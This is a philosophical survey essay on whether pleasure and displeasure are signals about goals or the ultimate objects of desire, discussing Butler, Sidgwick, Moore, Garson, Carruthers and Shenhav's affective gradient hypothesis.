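# Pleasure and displeasure in motivation: signals of how goals are going, or what agents ultimately pursue

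## What valence is and what is in dispute

Affect is the broad class of feelings that includes bodily pleasures and pains, emotions, moods, and felt desires such as hunger. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an affective state. Affective states accompany most of what people and animals do, and philosophers have argued since Plato about their role in motivation. Motivational hedonists hold that every ultimate desire, or desire for something for its own sake, is a desire for one's own pleasure or for the absence of one's own displeasure. The rival signal view is a family of accounts on which pleasant and unpleasant feelings carry information about needs and goals, or train the mind to serve them. On these accounts, the things an agent values are not the feelings themselves but things like water or a friend's recovery.

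### Affect, valence and arousal

Many kinds of mental state have valence. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Carruthers (2023) includes pain and tiredness, pleasant touch and orgasm, grief, fear, anger and joy, felt desires and repulsions, and moods such as anxiety or cheerfulness. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a paper on whether language models have anything that works like valence, adds boredom, nausea, humour, mental effort and the enjoyment of art. These states belong to one class because each feels good or bad to be in.

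Unpleasant states such as a throbbing toothache and vertigo have little in common as sensations. Philosophers disagree about whether all pleasant states share a single felt quality, a debate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* covers at some length. Fred Feldman described a man at the beach who smells the sea air and feels the sun on his skin, and held that the two sensations are utterly unlike. Eden Lin replies that each pleasure has two parts, a sensation and the pleasantness that goes with it, and that only the sensations differ. Psychologists mostly measure valence as if something like Lin's view were right. In *Nocturnal exposure to a preferred ambient scent does not affect dream emotionality*, for instance, participants rated their current state on nine-point scales from displeased to pleased, sad to glad and depressed to happy, whatever had caused it.

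Desires are harder to classify as pleasant or unpleasant than pains and joys. Thirst and hunger are usually unpleasant, but wanting something can also feel good. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that the urge to explore, which he called SEEKING, is pleasant in itself, and *Consciousness* offers an evolutionary reason: exploring leads to knowledge, and knowledge is adaptive. Carruthers thinks much of the difference depends on whether a person expects to succeed. She enjoys wanting something when she expects to get it, and feels frustrated when she sees that she won't.

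Valence is positive or negative and comes in degrees. It is an event rather than a stored belief. Williams points out that when someone stubs a toe, the unpleasantness begins sharply and then subsides, whereas the belief that stubbing a toe hurts was there before and remains afterwards. Valence also differs from knowing that one has got what one wanted, since a person can get something they strongly desired and feel little or no pleasure. Neuroscientists draw a related distinction between wanting, the pull of a thing, and liking, the pleasure of having it. Valence depends on the state of the body too. Food becomes less pleasant as a hungry person fills up, and warm air feels good to someone who is cold but bad to someone who is hot.

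Psychologists pair valence with a second dimension, arousal, which runs from calm to activated. As arousal rises, heart rate, breathing and sweating increase, and the body releases cortisol and adrenaline. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* uses a scheme from the psychologist James Russell to place familiar states on both dimensions. Elation is pleasant and high in arousal, anger unpleasant and high, calm pleasant and low, and sadness unpleasant and low. The scheme covers both emotions, which are usually short and directed at something, and moods, which last longer and need not be about anything in particular. *Conscious experience and emotion* notes that some psychologists doubt that arousal is a basic feature of affect, but that doubt matters little here because the dispute about motivation concerns valence.

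It is unsettled whether valence is a single dimension and whether it has to be conscious. Carruthers doubts that there is a single dimension with a midpoint, because the brain networks that process pleasantness are largely distinct from those that process unpleasantness. A mind can still compare a pleasure with a pain and trade one against the other. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers says that the signals the gut sends to the brain when it receives sugar and fat are unconscious pleasures. Many philosophers would not call anything unfelt a pleasure. Whether pleasure has to be felt matters for hedonism, because hedonists who say that people pursue pleasure ordinarily mean pleasure that people can feel.

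### The thirsty walker

A woman has been walking for hours in the heat and her bottle is empty. Her mouth is dry and the thirst is unpleasant. She hears a spring to her left, pictures herself drinking, and turns toward it.

A hedonist would say that a thirsty woman looking for a spring wants the pleasure of drinking and relief from thirst, and wants the water as a means to them. A progress-signal theorist would say that she wants the water, and that her feelings track how well she is progressing toward it. A reward-signal theorist would also say that she wants the water, and would add that the pleasure of the first swallows strengthens whatever led her to it, so that she will head for the next spring more readily.

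Theories differ on what counts as progress. In the control theory of the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, as summarised in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026), affect reflects the rate of movement toward or away from a goal. The walker could then feel better as soon as she starts getting closer to the water, even though her mouth is still dry. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (2026) instead makes negative affect proportional to the gap between the present state and the goal, weighted by how much the goal matters. The gap yields positive affect only once it has closed.

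### Three questions

Arguments about pleasure often conflate three questions: what valence evolved to do, what produces behaviour when an agent makes a choice, and what an agent values for its own sake.

On a common account, given in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026), valence evolved to mark inputs and internal states as things to approach or avoid. Without it, an animal would process everything as neutral, and its behaviour would be arbitrary with respect to survival. Vertebrates have circuits for this in the amygdala and the ventral striatum, two regions deep in the brain, and insects have comparable circuits in structures called mushroom bodies. Carruthers says valence has three roles. It enters into decisions when an animal imagines its options, it draws attention, and it drives learning. An outcome more pleasant than expected raises the value that the mind stores for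 outcomes of that kind, and a less pleasant one lowers it. His examples of primary reinforcers, whose value natural selection has fixed in advance, include drinking when thirsty.

When asking what produces behaviour at the moment of choice, it is easy to confuse a forecast with a feeling. An anticipated feeling is a prediction of how one will feel if one takes an option. An anticipatory feeling is one that a person has now, while imagining the option. The walker may predict that the water will be delicious and also feel a small lift as she pictures it. *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?* describes an experiment in which Schlösser and colleagues had students choose between $5 and a coin flip for $10. They asked the students how they felt "right now" about choosing an option, and how they would feel if it led to a given outcome. The students' reported present feelings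 predicted their choices independently of their forecasts and of how likely they thought each outcome was. So anticipatory feeling is not just a forecast, though a correlation in small gambles does not show that the feeling caused the choice. Whether forecasts give rise to present feelings is also disputed. According to *An Investigation on Integral Emotions as Parallel Predictors for Risky Financial Behavior*, George Loewenstein and colleagues hold in their risk-as-feelings framework that they do, while Schlösser and colleagues reply that neither need trigger the other.

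Some behaviour may not need pleasure or displeasure. On Carruthers's reading of the science, appraising an approaching bear as dangerous directly triggers motor plans for running or freezing, and separately produces the unpleasantness of fear.

What an agent values for its own sake depends on the content of her desires. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, defines an instrumental desire as one that an agent has only because she believes that satisfying it will promote the satisfaction of another desire. All other desires are ultimate. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would still have the desire if she lost that belief. If the walker learned that the sound came from a road and not a spring, she would no longer want to leave the path, but she would still want water. The hedonist claims that she would also stop wanting water if she stopped believing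 that drinking would please or relieve her.

### Why an answer to one does not settle another

Even if valence evolved because it steered animals toward what kept them alive and breeding, a person guided by it need not want to leave descendants. *Intelligence and Moral Development* finds this confusion of evolved function with motive in the sociobiologist Richard Alexander, who moved from a theory about genes to the suggestion that people deceive themselves about their true motives. Hedonists can make a similar mistake by concluding that an animal wants pleasure because pleasure evolved to guide its drinking. The animal might want the water instead, since natural selection could have used either desire to get it to drink.

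We can also know the function of valence without knowing what governs a particular choice. Garson recounts an experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson in which a rat drank sugar water and, hours later, the experimenter made the rat nauseous. The next time, the rat still went after the sugar water. It felt sick only when it tasted the drink again, and it then quickly lost the goal of drinking it. The rat's choice followed the drink's old value, and displeasure revised the goal only afterward.

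For hedonism, the most important step is from the claim that pleasure causes a choice to the claim that pleasure is what the person desires. The walker's small lift at the thought of the spring may tip her into turning without being what she chooses. According to the publisher's description of Carruthers's *Human Motives*, present anticipatory feelings become part of how a person represents her options and make those options attractive or repulsive, and she need not believe that any of them will bring her pleasure. Carruthers accepts that motivational hedonism would follow if pleasure were simply an intrinsically good property of experience, but he avoids that conclusion with a theory on which pleasure represents its object as good. Valence-driven choice is therefore compatible with both hedonism and its denial, and deciding between them requires further claims about what valence is.

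Ethical hedonism is a separate claim, that only pleasure is good and only displeasure is bad. Jeremy Bentham asserted it together with the psychological thesis in the first two sentences of one book, but a person can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks that people often seek fame or revenge for its own sake can still believe that these are worth having only for the pleasure they bring. It is also consistent to think that everyone pursues only pleasure but that other things, such as knowledge or beauty, are good too.

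### The agent and its subsystems

Confusion also arises from moving between claims about an agent and claims about the parts of its mind. A subsystem is a part with its own inputs and function. The circuit that tracks thirst, for example, takes in signs of fluid depletion, and its function is to get the animal to replace the fluid. Describing this function explains why the circuit exists, but does not attribute a desire to the circuit or to the walker. Her kidneys also help to regulate her fluids, but it does not follow that she wants concentrated urine. A goal of the whole agent is something that she can represent, plan for and weigh against other goals. For example, she can decide to keep walking and drink at the hut, or to give the first cup to her companion.

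Dickinson places valence where these two levels meet. On his hedonic interface theory, as Garson presents it, an animal has represented goals and beliefs on one side and reflexes, habits and bodily responses on the other. Goals can diverge from what the body needs, and people often invent biologically destructive ones. Pleasure and displeasure correct this by changing a goal's value according to how the body responds when the animal attains it. The walker's goal is water, and the pleasure of drinking helps maintain that goal.

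Garson uses the theory to separate two doctrines that are both called hedonism. His "inferential hedonism" is motivational hedonism as defined above. Reinforcement hedonism allows ultimate desires for anything, but holds that they persist only because satisfying them, or imagining them satisfied, is pleasant. For example, a monk can keep a lifelong, unfulfilled desire for sex because he enjoys thinking about it. This is a signal view despite its name, since the monk may ultimately want sex and not the enjoyment of thinking about it. Garson still calls it hedonism because, on his account, a desire dies out if it is no longer linked to pleasure. He concedes that Dickinson's results also fit inferential hedonism, so his preference for reinforcement hedonism rests on separate arguments against inferential hedonism.

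Everyday behaviour fits both sides. Pain makes a cook pull her hand off a hot pan, and a headache makes her take a painkiller, which dulls the feeling without treating its cause. Williams counts both kinds of action among the normal effects of valence. Taking the painkiller does not establish hedonism, because motivational pluralism, the claim that people have ultimate desires for things besides their own pleasure, allows that they want relief too. A hedonist can also explain the hot pan, by treating an unburnt hand as a means to avoiding pain. If the walker took a tablet that stopped the feeling of thirst for an hour but left her as dehydrated as before, she would very likely still go on to the spring. The hedonist will say that she expects to feel worse later if she does not, and the pluralist will say that she also wants to stay alive.

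## Hedonism about motives and Butler's objection

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BCE, held that pleasure is the goal of life. Ancient writers report that he argued for this by observing that newborn animals and babies pursue pleasure and avoid pain before anyone has taught them to, so nature must have made them that way. This is good evidence that pleasure and pain move people from the start, but weaker evidence that nothing else does, since a baby who turns to the breast looks the same whether she wants the milk or the pleasure of drinking it.

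In the 1780s, Jeremy Bentham called pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of mankind and held that they determine everything people do. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, quotes a stronger claim of Bentham's, that in every act a person takes whatever course seems to him, at that moment, likely to contribute most to his own happiness. Hedonists can hold the weaker view that people always pursue some pleasure or some relief from displeasure, even if it is not the greatest available. This view is consistent with John Stuart Mill's admission that people often choose a nearer pleasure while knowing that it is the lesser one, as when they ruin their health through indulgence.

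Mill also argued, in *Utilitarianism*, that people desire nothing but happiness as an end. He needed this premise to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. One objection is that people seem to want money, fame and virtue for their own sake. Mill replied that they first want these things as means to happiness and later come to want them as parts of it. What Garson calls inferential hedonism leaves room for this, because it allows a desire to rest on the belief that its object causes one's pleasure or partly constitutes it. But Mill's reply is ambiguous. A miser who wants the enjoyable awareness of being rich fits hedonism. If he wants the money itself, and "part of his happiness" only means that he would be miserable without it, a pluralist can accept Mill's reply too.

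Mill ultimately asked his readers to look into their own minds, expecting them to find that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one psychological fact. Sidgwick pointed out that if this were so, denying Mill's claim would be a contradiction, and nobody would need to look into their own mind to check it. He blamed an ambiguity in the word "pleasure". When we say a man does something "as he pleases", we usually mean only that he chooses to do it, and in that sense it is trivially true that people desire what pleases them. Hedonism is worth arguing about only if pleasure is understood as a kind of feeling.

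### One explanation for every motive

Much of hedonism's appeal comes from its simplicity. In *On Pleasure, Emotion, and Striving*, the psychologist Karl Duncker (1941) thought that its keenest modern statement came from Immanuel Kant, who was describing people's natural inclinations and wanted to keep duty separate from them. Kant wrote that just as a man who needs money to spend does not care whether the gold came from a mountain or a river, a man who cares only for enjoyment asks how much pleasure a thing will give and for how long. If pleasure works like money, people can compare a concert with a sandwich on a single scale.

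Hedonism would also explain why people accept substitutes. Duncker met a little girl who was crying because she could not go on a ride, and she cheered up when he gave her a piece of candy. The ride and the candy had little in common except that she enjoyed both. He also knew a boy who stuck one leg out of bed on cold nights only because he enjoyed feeling it get warm again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the argument from economy on the grounds that unity is only one merit in a theory, and that someone could build an equally unified account around survival or self-improvement. This seems a little unfair to hedonism, because people normally feel pleasure when they get what they want, whereas much of what they want does nothing for their survival. *Butler's Stone* (Tilley 2018) calls this link between pleasure and getting what we want the "correlation claim". John Tilley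 reports that he often hears people infer hedonism from it. They reason that if getting what we want normally pleases us, then pleasure is probably what we were after.

### Butler's argument

The classic attack on this reasoning came from Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). Butler distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular" passions and appetites for external things such as food, esteem, or the good or harm of another person. By "external" he meant anything other than one's own happiness or enjoyment.

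In the same sermon, Butler answered a bad argument for calling every action self-love, which is that every desire belongs to the person who has it and satisfying it pleases that person. He replied that we would then need new words for the obvious difference between a man who coolly calculates what will be to his advantage and one who accepts certain ruin to take revenge or save a friend.

His best-known argument is about food and stones, and it runs roughly as follows.

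1. People enjoy getting some external things and not others. Eating food pleases them and swallowing a stone does not.
2. The reason is that they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure comes from getting what they already wanted.
3. So the desire for food must come before the pleasure of eating it.
4. So people desire food itself, which is distinct from the pleasure of eating it.
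5. So people desire something other than pleasure for its own sake.

Many philosophers long thought that this settled the matter, but Elliott Sober (1992) argued that it does not, and he repeated the point with the biologist David Sloan Wilson in their book *Unto Others* (1998). Suppose a woman wants pleasure and believes that bread will give her some. She therefore comes to want bread, eats it, and enjoys it. Her pleasure comes after her desire for bread, as Butler said, but her desire for pleasure came first and produced the desire for bread. *Altruism and hedonism* (2021), a course handout on their book, describes Butler's mistake as confusing pleasure with the desire for pleasure.

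Butler's argument therefore fails at its last step, from wanting food to wanting it for its own sake. A hedonist can accept that the woman wants bread and add that she wants it only because she expects to enjoy it. In Sober's terms, hedonism is a claim about why people want things, and Butler's premises cover only what they want.

Step 2 also claims too much. A cool breeze can please someone who had no wish for one. Sidgwick gave sights, sounds and smells as further examples. He agreed with Butler that people desire things other than pleasure, but thought it conceivable that all our primary desires might aim at pleasures of this sort. Step 2 becomes plausible if Butler says only that some pleasures depend on an earlier desire, but the conclusion still does not follow.

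Lord Kames, a Scottish judge and philosopher, tried to close that gap in 1751. He argued that if I have no desire to do a kind deed, doing it will not gratify me. I therefore can have no prospect of gratification until I have the desire, so the prospect cannot explain the desire. Tilley shows why this fails. People can expect to enjoy something before they want it, because a trusted friend has recommended it or because it resembles things they have enjoyed. Sidgwick's example of a game also counts against Kames's argument. An ordinary player does not care about winning before the game starts. He begins playing for the excitement of the contest, which he can look forward to even though he will not feel it until he has begun to want to win.

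### What is left of the argument

Butler's premise still somewhat weakens the inference from the correlation claim. Suppose a fan is delighted that her team has won. If Butler is right about such pleasures, she is delighted because she wanted the win and got it, whether she wanted it for its own sake or for the enjoyment. Her delight is therefore no evidence about which of the two it was. A hedonistic explanation of the regularity has to assume, as Tilley notes, that people are good at predicting what will please them. Butler's premise explains much of the regularity without that assumption.

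How much this weakens hedonism depends on how many pleasures work like the fan's. Tilley does not defend the premise, and it is much more convincing for victories and reunions than for the taste of sugar. For simple bodily pleasures, the hedonist can still say that people learned what felt good and sought it again.

Butler may also have been arguing against a cruder form of hedonism, which Tilley calls "reductive". A reductive hedonist holds that every desire is directly a desire for pleasure, so a man who says he wants a new watch really wants the pleasure he connects with owning one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Butler, and David Hume after him, arguably refuted this view by listing appetites for food, esteem, fame and vengeance. Tilley is more cautious, with some reason. A reductive hedonist will read "an appetite for food" as "an appetite for the pleasure we connect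 with food", and Butler cannot object to that reading without assuming what he set out to prove. The list will persuade anyone who has not already accepted the theory, which few people seem ever to have held.

### Feinberg's regress

Joel Feinberg offered a different objection in *Psychological Egoism* (1958). If all anyone desires is satisfaction, it is presumably the satisfaction of their desires. But those desires are also for satisfaction, so we have to ask again what would satisfy them, and we never reach anything a person could set out to get.

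This argument works against the view that pleasure simply is getting what one wants, but not against the view that pleasure is a feeling. A desire for a feeling has a definite object, just as a desire for warmth does, so there is no further question about what is desired.

Hedonists therefore have to be careful about which theory of pleasure they adopt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chris Heathwood holds that a sensory pleasure is a sensation that a person has while both believing and desiring that she has it. On this account, a sensation of warmth counts as a pleasure partly because the person desires it. If she desired the warmth only for the sake of pleasure, the explanation would be circular in the way Feinberg described. So a hedonist who accepts Heathwood's account seems to need some desires for sensations and not for pleasure as such. A hedonist who takes pleasantness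 to be a felt quality avoids this problem.

### The paradox of hedonism

Butler also warned that self-love can defeat itself. A person preoccupied with his own interest may miss enjoyments that others are free to notice, and Butler compared him to a parent whose excessive fondness does the child no good. Sidgwick developed this into what he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism, that the impulse toward pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too dominant.

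Sidgwick thought that focusing on pleasure interferes with active enjoyments in particular. A glutton can think about the pleasures of eating all day without spoiling his appetite. But a huntsman who keeps checking how much fun he is having does not become fully absorbed in the chase, and an artist has to stop thinking about the pleasure of painting in order to feel it. Sidgwick remarked that many middle-aged Englishmen find business more agreeable than amusement, but would hardly find it so if they were always thinking about the pleasure while doing it.

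Sidgwick concluded that egoistic hedonism is "practically self-limiting" as a method, since anyone who wants the most pleasure should to some extent put it out of mind. He did not think this was hard, because people constantly forget their ends while pursuing the means. He also thought that the conflict between desiring pleasure and desiring other things is brief, since the two desires usually alternate in a person's mind, and that the greatest happiness generally comes from this alternation.

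The paradox shows that pleasure-seekers do better when they focus on other things, but it leaves open whether they want those things for their own sake. Even if people enjoy the chase only when they are absorbed in catching the fox, that absorption is a fact about their attention and doesn't settle whether they want to catch it only to have fun. A driver on a bad road may think about nothing but the next bend, yet want to get round it only in order to get home. The huntsman's desire to catch the fox could fill his mind in the same way and still be instrumental.

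Sidgwick's game player is a harder case for hedonism. Before the game he wants excitement, and to get it he must come to want to win. The excitement depends on having that desire, not on satisfying it, since he can lose and still enjoy the game. So his desire to win does not seem instrumental in Garson's sense, because he does not have it for the sake of what winning would bring. He took up the game for pleasure and, if Sidgwick has described him correctly, ended up wanting something else. Sidgwick thought benevolence can start the same way. A person may cultivate affection for others because affection is pleasant, and then come to want to do them good for their sake.

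A hedonist can reply that once the game is under way, the player expects winning to feel good, and this expectation keeps him trying. Sidgwick called that a "palpable mistake", since the player expects to enjoy winning only because he wants to win. But the desire might produce the expectation and then depend on it. To decide, we would need to know whether the player would keep trying if he became convinced that winning would give him no pleasure, and introspection is not much help with that.

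### Can hedonism be tested?

Hedonists usually answer counterexamples by reinterpreting the motive. They say that a soldier who dies to save her comrades wanted the half-second of feeling heroic, and that a parent who gives up his comfort for his child was enjoying his own good intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into a dilemma, drawing on Karl Popper's complaint that no observation could refute psychoanalysis. If someone has to choose between a wrestling session that will hurt his knees and an evening at home with a plate of linguine, a hedonist can say of either choice that he expected to like it better, so neither choice could refute hedonism. If hedonists instead commit themselves to a testable claim, apparent counterexamples are everywhere.

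Appeals to unconscious motives make the problem worse, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions of hedonism rely more on unconscious desires than on conscious ones. Sidgwick conceded that it would be difficult to disprove that pleasure is always our unconscious aim. Getting what we want normally brings some pleasure, and he saw no clear way to find out what we aim at without relying on introspection.

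The charge is fair against the retellings, but it also applies to hedonism's opponents. Duncker traced to Butler the theory that pleasure comes from successful striving, and called it "hormism". His imaginary hormist has to explain why people sometimes stumble on a flavour they never wanted and find it delicious. The hormist suggests that the body was unconsciously striving for some chemical in the food. For pleasant colours and sounds, he proposes that the eye and the ear crave stimulation. He admits to being "pretty generous" with such strivings. A pluralist can likewise explain any action by adding an ultimate desire to perform it.

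Either side can strengthen its case by saying what else a motive should lead a person to do. Sidgwick used this approach to separate hunger from the desire for the pleasures of eating. Hunger moves a man to eat, whereas a gourmand who wants the pleasure will sometimes delay eating to make it last. Similarly, a person who wants only to escape the distress of an unfulfilled desire may give up the desire. Duncker describes a newcomer at a party who cannot join in with a group of old friends and finally stops wanting to. Sidgwick applied the same idea to sympathy. The easiest way to stop feeling bad about someone's suffering is often to think about something else rather than to help, and psychologists later used this difference to design experiments on helping.

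Hedonism makes the testable prediction that a person will stop wanting something once she expects no pleasure or relief from it. Garson therefore thinks that a decisive refutation would have to document a person who wants something while expecting no pleasure at all from it. This is a demanding test, and when he wrote in 2016 he knew of no well-documented case. Sober and Wilson instead based their case against hedonism on the evolution of parental care.

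### A pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure

So far we have considered only expected pleasure, as when the woman wants bread because she expects to enjoy it. Sidgwick's definition of psychological hedonism also covers present pleasure, since it includes pleasures "actual or prospective". Some of hedonism's plausibility comes from the actual ones, because people do seem to be drawn by thoughts that are pleasant to have.

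G. E. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, explained the difference with a glass of port. On his own tentative theory, the idea of drinking the port gives him pleasure now, and that pleasure helps to produce his desire for the port. On the hedonist's theory, he thinks of a pleasure he does not yet feel and wants that pleasure. Both theories allow him to say that he wants the port because of pleasure, but in different senses. Borrowing a phrase from F. H. Bradley, Moore said that hedonists confuse "a pleasant thought" with "the thought of a pleasure". He found this confusion in Mill, who held that we can desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant the idea of it is. Taken literally, Mill's claim is about the pleasantness of the idea, not about any future pleasure.

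Moore also gave a weaker argument. He said that if he desired only pleasure, nothing would direct him to the port rather than to a glass of wormwood, so the port must be part of what he desires. A hedonist can reply that Moore's beliefs direct him, because he thinks that port will please him and wormwood will not.

Duncker doubted that the thought of a desired thing gives any actual pleasure. He asked a friend whether the image of eating a plate of strawberries was pleasant, and the friend said it was. But when asked to choose, the friend preferred real strawberries to the image, even poor ones, as long as they were at all pleasant. Duncker concluded that no imagined pleasure, however great, equals even a small felt one, and that the feeling that accompanies a desired image is therefore imagined rather than actual. He added that for an explorer dying of thirst, the image of water is torture.

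The strawberries do not quite prove this, because Duncker assumed that his friend was choosing the more pleasant option. The friend may simply have wanted strawberries, in which case his choice doesn't show how pleasant the image was. The explorer is better evidence that a desired image need not feel good on balance, though Duncker allowed that bodily misery might be masking some real pleasure.

Even if Moore was right that a present pleasure helps to cause every desire, motivational hedonism would not follow. Moore already has the pleasure of thinking about the port, and he wants the port itself, which he lacks. A hedonist might reply that he wants to keep the pleasant thought going, since pleasure, as Sidgwick granted, moves people to prolong it. That would make pleasure the aim again, but it fits badly with what people do. If the thirsty walker wanted only to prolong the pleasure of picturing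 the spring, she could sit in the shade and keep picturing it. Instead she walks to the water, and Duncker's friend asks for the berries. The present-pleasure version can still lead back to hedonism if felt pleasantness is itself the value people respond to when they choose. Carruthers takes this possibility seriously, and it depends on what valence is.

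## Expected feeling as the only value that drives action

In *The affective gradient hypothesis* (2024), the psychologist Amitai Shenhav proposed that affect is the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour, from reaching for a snack to choosing a career. Most models of decision-making use "cold" value, an estimate of expected reward or utility that need not feel like anything. Shenhav thinks people have no cold values. His proposal doesn't cover reflexes and some habits, which many psychologists think run without any estimate of value.

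Shenhav argues that feelings can drive action even though most people get through much of the day without any strong emotion, because he also counts mild and brief feelings, such as being moderately pleased with one's lunch or a moment of dread at the thought of having left one's coffee at home. He argues that feelings can also guide something like writing a grant application, though they may seem too automatic for that, because they come attached to thoughts, which people can call up on purpose.

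### From imagined states to actions

People carry an internal model of their surroundings, which they use to revisit past situations and imagine future ones. Shenhav assumes that every situation, or "state", that a person can represent has affective features, much as every visible object has a colour. Eating a muffin, for example, has a taste and some degree of pleasantness and arousal. These features arise when a person eats the muffin, remembers eating it or imagines eating it, whether she thought of it because of a poster or while deliberately considering options for breakfast.

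A person can have several states in mind at once, or switch quickly between them. The more vivid and accessible a state is, the stronger the feeling it produces. States that seem unlikely or far off therefore have less influence, however good or bad they would be.

Each available action makes some of these states more likely and others less likely. In the simplest version of the idea, we could score an action by multiplying, for each state in mind, how good it would feel, how much the action changes its chances, and how vividly it comes to mind, then adding up the results. Shenhav claims only that people adjust their actions and attention, moment by moment, toward states they expect to feel better and away from those they expect to feel worse, without committing to this sum. This adjustment is the "gradient" in the hypothesis's name.

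His main example is a researcher with a grant deadline. She can imagine winning the grant, submitting it on time, or missing the deadline, but she is also getting hungry and tired, and an email has just arrived. Winning would feel best, but it is remote and uncertain, so the thought of submitting on time or missing the deadline probably does more to keep her writing. Opening the email would relieve a small uncertainty and might bring a pleasant surprise. She writes as long as the feelings connected with the deadline are the most salient, and goes to get lunch when hunger becomes more salient. The same process operates within the task, because submitting requires finished sections, and thinking about whether one of her aims is viable also brings up feelings.

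Shenhav added the idea of "affective cliffs" at a seminar in March 2026, which Hadi (2026) wrote up in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*. A person listening to a talk does not normally think about walking out. If her phone buzzes and the thought occurs to her, she immediately feels how terrible leaving would be, and she stays. Shenhav thinks that such dormant possibilities do much to keep behaviour on course. But she does not have that feeling until she considers leaving, so something else must keep her in her seat before then.

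### Four older roles for feeling

Shenhav contrasts his view with four roles that researchers have given feelings. In some models, feelings are by-products of valuations the brain has already made. Happiness, for example, may reflect accumulated prediction errors, the differences between the rewards a person receives and those she expected. Other researchers think people learn from feelings. Enjoying a meal raises the value the brain stores for the restaurant, and that value guides the next choice. Feelings can also be inputs at the moment of choice, as when someone considers how a loss would feel, or when a bad mood affects her judgment of an unrelated risk. Many psychologists also describe a separate "hot" system, whose cravings compete with the calmer plans of a "cold" one.

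All four leave room for a value that is not a feeling, and Shenhav thinks this creates problems. If this cold value has an independent source, we need to know what that source is and how the brain weighs cold value against hot. If it comes from feelings, we need to know how the brain turns feelings about meals, holidays and partners into one abstract quantity that still adjusts when circumstances change. He allows that these puzzles may be solvable, so they are a reason to try a simpler theory but not evidence that the older ones are false. He also seems to need something like the learning role, because outcomes must acquire their affective features somehow.

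### What ranks the goals

Shenhav's main argument is that theories of goal-directed behaviour cannot explain how people select their goals. Early models of cognitive control described how a person could override an automatic response, for instance by naming the colour of a printed word instead of reading it. They did not explain what triggered this control, so they seemed to need a homunculus, a little person inside the head who decided when to step in. In later models, the brain monitors for errors and conflicts relative to the current goal, which removes the need for a homunculus.

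In a laboratory the experimenter supplies the goal, but a researcher at her desk has to choose for herself whether to write a grant, take a phone call or go to the gym. Shenhav calls the challenge of explaining how she chooses the "homungoalus" problem. What a person finds rewarding already depends on her goals, so it is hard to explain the choice by saying that the brain adds up the expected reward for each possible goal and picks the best. People also put up with hunger and pain for the sake of social goals, which counts against a fixed order of priority with bodily needs first.

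Shenhav's solution is to stop treating goals as causes. On his account, a researcher writing a grant proposal keeps writing because she expects that stopping would feel worse, and she switches when something else promises a more salient improvement in how she feels. When we say her goal is to finish the grant, we are describing this pattern. At the seminar, Hadi suggested that a brain circuit could choose an action through learned dynamics, with no values and no homunculus. Shenhav replied that the brain would have to prepare in advance for every combination of goal and environment, which might work in a video game but probably not in ordinary life.

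This argument is weakest on where the feelings come from. The obvious reason missing the deadline would feel bad to her is that she wants the grant, just as, on Butler's account, a fan's delight at a victory depends on her having wanted her team to win. In that case, the ranking of her feelings reflects an earlier ranking of her goals. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, for example, starts with weighted goals and computes affect from them. Shenhav could reply that her dread comes from past reprimands and disappointments and doesn't require a goal. But he lists how outcomes acquire their affective features as an open question, so he has not yet shown that feelings can rank goals without themselves depending on goals.

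A related difficulty is that people seek different feelings. Some go skiing for elation, while others go hiking for serenity. Shenhav suggests that this difference may depend on which outcomes most easily come to mind and what people associate with them. He also considers the possibility that each person has a setting that makes some kinds of feeling more attractive than others. If so, that setting is a preference that the feelings themselves do not explain.

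### Whether the researcher wants a feeling

Shenhav writes that people make decisions because doing so serves to optimise affect. This is a claim about the process that produces action. It resembles motivational hedonism, but it leaves open what the researcher desires for its own sake.

Part of the difficulty is that his account does not distinguish anticipated from anticipatory feeling. He seems to mean a forecast when he says that people act to improve their expected affect, but a feeling they have while imagining when he says that imagined states evoke feelings, and that vivid ones evoke them more strongly. A woman making a will can have the second without the first. She may feel glad now at the thought of her daughter keeping the house, although she does not expect to be alive to feel anything when it happens. If present feelings can motivate her, this gladness is enough to explain why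 she makes the will. But if only forecasts of her own feelings can, she must be seeking a feeling she expects to have before she dies, such as relief at having signed.

On the second reading, she could want the house to go to her daughter for its own sake. Smithies's *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* develops a view of this kind. It analyses desiring something as being disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it. Pleasure is then part of what it is to have the desire, and the thing desired can be anything. This is close to Moore's account of the glass of port.

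### What would count against the hypothesis

Some of Shenhav's predictions follow from older theories too. For example, he predicts that people choosing between foods or gambles will be guided more by how the outcomes feel to them than by the objective size of the reward, and he cites three studies in support.

Shenhav's more distinctive prediction is that expected feelings determine whether people engage with a task at all. Suppose a volunteer has to say which of two shapes is larger. Neither shape matters to her, but she can imagine looking incompetent, and on his account this is why she tries instead of pressing buttons at random or walking out. Her effort should increase after a mistake draws her attention to the possibility of failure, and drop when success seems assured. He also predicts that similar brain activity will represent an outcome whether a cue brings it to mind automatically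 or a person thinks of it while planning. And whether someone resists a dessert should depend on how strongly she feels about the prospect of eating it and of others judging her for gaining weight, not on a contest between her present and future selves.

Some early evidence fits this hypothesis. Hadi reports work by one of Shenhav's students, who asked people to list their goals for the coming day and say how they would feel about the outcomes of completing or not completing each one. The displeasure people expected from not completing a goal was a better predictor of which goals they pursued than the pleasure they expected from completing it. However, people may expect to feel bad about not doing something because they already intend to do it. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) found that the brain circuits that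 predicted how people responded to incentives also predicted their arousal and motivation. The paper describes the data as consistent with accounts based on anticipated affect, but the incentives were monetary, and the same results would be expected if cold value drove behaviour and feelings accompanied it.

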